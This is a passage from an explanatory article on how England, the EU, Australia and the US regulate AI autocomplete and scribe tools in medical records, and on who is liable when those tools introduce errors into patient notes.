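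An inline continuation tool would need the same two safety cases, with different hazards. Its maker would have to list sentences unsupported by the record as a hazard, and the hospital would have to decide whether junior doctors may use the tool for follow-up plans. The tool might also be a medical device. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that summarises with generative AI, which it considers likely to qualify as a device. By analogy, a tool that writes new sentences from the record is closer to the summarising software, and a term list is closer to the transcribing software. Device status wouldn't guarantee an outside review, because makers of devices in the lowest risk class declare their own compliance.

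DCB0129 and DCB0160 don't require one either. The safety officer who approves a hospital's safety case works for the hospital, which may already have bought the software. The officer can stop a launch, but under pressure can also approve a hazard log that lists "the clinician checks the output" as the control for every hazard.

Healthwatch England's findings show that errors still reach patients in this system. Digital Trends, drawing on a report in *The Guardian*, describes one in which a patient's MRI summary said "null demyelination", but an AI tool dropped the "null" and recorded demyelination, which is damage linked to multiple sclerosis. The tool was not autocomplete, but the labelling rule published for the Boston tool would make the same mistake, because "null" isn't among its six negation words.

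Safety standards are mandatory in England, so Digital Trends overstates the case there when it describes the tools that doctors use in Britain and Australia as unregulated. The errors may have come from tools whose makers or users ignored the standards, or from tools whose safety cases were complete but didn't prevent them. The first problem calls for enforcement and the second for better evidence, but patients' reports alone can't show which was more common.

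### The European Union and Australia

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. EU guidance excludes software that only stores data, communicates it or performs simple searches. Autocomplete that offers a list of terms mainly searches for a word, so it probably falls outside the regulation, although ranking the terms for each patient goes somewhat beyond simple search.

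In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a prescribing program was a medical device insofar as it used a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. A single program can therefore contain some functions that are medical devices and others that are not. For example, a note editor could offer ordinary spelling correction and, in the same text box, a diagnosis function that needs approval.

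Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. An inline tool sold to propose treatment would very likely need this assessment, while one sold only to rephrase recorded findings has a better case for avoiding it. Hospitals that build a tool for their own patients, as Freiburg did, can use an exemption from parts of the regulation if they meet certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet the need.

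The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need a notified body. Makers must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and the act names automation bias as something overseers need to be aware of. These duties would not normally apply to a term list outside device law. As passed in 2024, the act applied the duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028, so a hospital buying a tool now shouldn't count on the act for protection.

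Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, similarly treats a scribe that only records what was said as ordinary software. If the scribe proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician never mentioned, it is usually a device and the supplier must register it. By the same reasoning, a term list would not need registration, but a tool that completes "continue" with a drug and a new dose could. Digital Trends reported that Australian health authorities warned doctors in 2026 against over-relying on unvetted AI transcription software, citing privacy gaps and clinical hazards.

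### Who answers for the error

None of these rules specify who pays if the woman with multiple sclerosis is harmed because her record wrongly lists a heart disease. Topaz and colleagues describe liability for AI scribes' errors as unresolved, and report that the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons has asked for changes to make civil liability law clearer.

Topaz and colleagues describe how speech recognition errors harmed patients before language models came into use. One report read "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. Another error confused the location of a tumour, and surgeons operated on the wrong site.

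A fair division would start from what each party could have prevented:

- *The developer* controls the vocabulary, the ranking, the negation rule and the updates. If the list shows two identical lines reading "MS", no hospital or doctor designed that.
- *The hospital* chooses the tool and the departments that use it. It also decides whether to train staff, read the logs and act on complaints.
- *The clinician* decides what to accept and is often the only one who knows what the patient said.

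The developer, the hospital and the doctor can all be at fault for the same error. For example, the developer may have known that users confused two diseases in the autocomplete list and not told its customers, the hospital may have ignored two earlier reports, and the doctor may have signed the note without rereading it. Blaming only the doctor would leave the list unchanged, and the next patient would face the same risk.

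Courts divide responsibility less clearly. In England, a patient harmed by a hospital doctor would normally claim against the NHS trust, which employs the doctor and is liable for their negligence. In the United States, the patient could sue the doctor, the hospital and perhaps the developer, but the developer can argue that a trained professional read the suggestion and chose to accept it. The developer's contract may also make the hospital responsible for checking suggestions.

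In the EU, claims against developers are about to become easier. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely. The directive would help the woman if a wrong label led to treatment that injured her, but not if it only led to a wasted appointment.

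### What a signature can vouch for

Most arrangements for autocomplete leave final responsibility with the signing clinician, for good reasons. Only the doctor who agreed on a two-week review can tell at once that a suggested "six months" is wrong, and the developer can't find out through testing what was agreed. Doctors also already sign for text they didn't compose, such as templates, dictation and scribes' drafts, and it would be odd to excuse them from reading a sentence because a computer suggested it.

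When one person is responsible for a note, colleagues know whom to ask about it, and patients who find an error know who can correct it. If developers had to answer for every wrong word, doctors would have less reason to read what they sign.

But a doctor can sign a note, and so take responsibility for it, without checking it. In the experiments and trials on review, clinicians regularly let plausible errors through, and they let through more when the error appeared where they expected text. Lack of time is part of the problem. HealthDay (2026) quotes Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, who finds correcting an AI scribe's notes "too much work" and worries that managers will book more patients because of the expected time savings. If they do, clinicians will spend less time reading each note before they sign it.

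When autocomplete also labels terms with codes, a doctor can correctly confirm the text "h/o MS" without confirming that the software chose the right disease. It would be unreasonable to treat the signature as approval of a code the doctor couldn't see. Either the editor should show the meaning of doubtful codes before the doctor signs, or the developer and the hospital should answer for them.

Relying on the signature also does not remove the cause of an error. If 50 doctors a year pick the wrong line and each corrects or apologises for their own note, the developer may never hear about the errors, even though a change to the list could prevent most of them at once.

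It therefore makes sense to keep the clinician's signature as one control and to measure its failure rate, as with any other control. If a hazard log says only "clinician reviews and signs", the hospital is assuming that doctors catch every error. The log could instead record that doctors in tests miss, say, 20% of wrong diagnoses, and the hospital would have to show that the remaining controls are good enough.

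### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that the American model cards cost a lot and did little. Developers told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with the cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* lists the lack of demonstrated clinical utility among the office's reasons for dropping them. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs.

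They also expect more competition. HealthDay cites a 2022 study that found the suppliers Epic and Oracle Health held more than 70% of the hospital market. Large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than new ones can. Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners, which advises digital health companies, calls federal regulation the biggest obstacle to clinical innovation. The scribe company Abridge supports the changes because AI is developing so fast.

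Fast updates may also make autocomplete safer. If every update needed outside approval, a developer that discovered the confusion over "MS" might have to wait months to fix it. Slow approval would also keep hospitals on older models, which may make more mistakes.

Those who want stricter rules reply that when a developer stops doing the work, its customers have to do it. Hospitals and clinicians told ONC that removing standard disclosures would leave them to vet AI themselves. The same checking also costs more in total when every customer repeats it. If 100 hospitals each paid £30,000 to review 3,000 notes, they would spend £3 million on what one developer could largely do once and publish. Each hospital would still need to run smaller local tests.

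The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rule as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). HealthDay reported that the association called the information on model cards critical to patient safety, and that the American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could increase liability costs.

Raj Ratwani, who studies how people use technology at the American hospital system MedStar Health, is more concerned about the loss of user testing. His example is a doctor who tries to order Tylenol and has to choose among 30 versions with different doses and purposes. A term list has the same weakness, which developers can find by watching doctors use the list but not by replaying old notes. Ratwani also says there is no federal safeguard for vetting scribe software, so in his view the government is loosening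 rules that were already weak.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things when they discuss the model cards. A doctor with a patient waiting was unlikely to read about training data, so low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the cards were worthless. They are better suited to the person who writes the hospital's safety case. But they wouldn't have included the figure an autocomplete safety case most needs, which is how often doctors accept wrong suggestions. Restoring the old rule would therefore help less than its defenders suggest.

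Suppliers are divided on disclosure. The EHR Association (2026), their American trade group, welcomed several of ONC's decisions in the final rule. But earlier in the year its chair, Leigh Burchell, told HealthDay that members held many different views on model cards, and that the group still thought companies should be open about the data their AI relies on.

Much of the dispute is therefore over whether the law or the customer should make developers disclose. ONC expects competition to give hospitals more choice, though in its analysis it assumes that developers will invest their savings instead of lowering prices. A large health system can refuse to buy a tool that comes without test results, but a small rural hospital with one practical choice of record system has much less power to insist on seeing them.

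Customers also have trouble comparing products when results stay private. A study for the Veterans Health Administration, the American health service for former soldiers, compared 11 ambient scribes in five simulated visits and found their notes worse overall than those written by people, according to HealthDay. The researchers didn't name the products, citing "contractual reasons", so other hospitals can't use the study to avoid the worst scribes.
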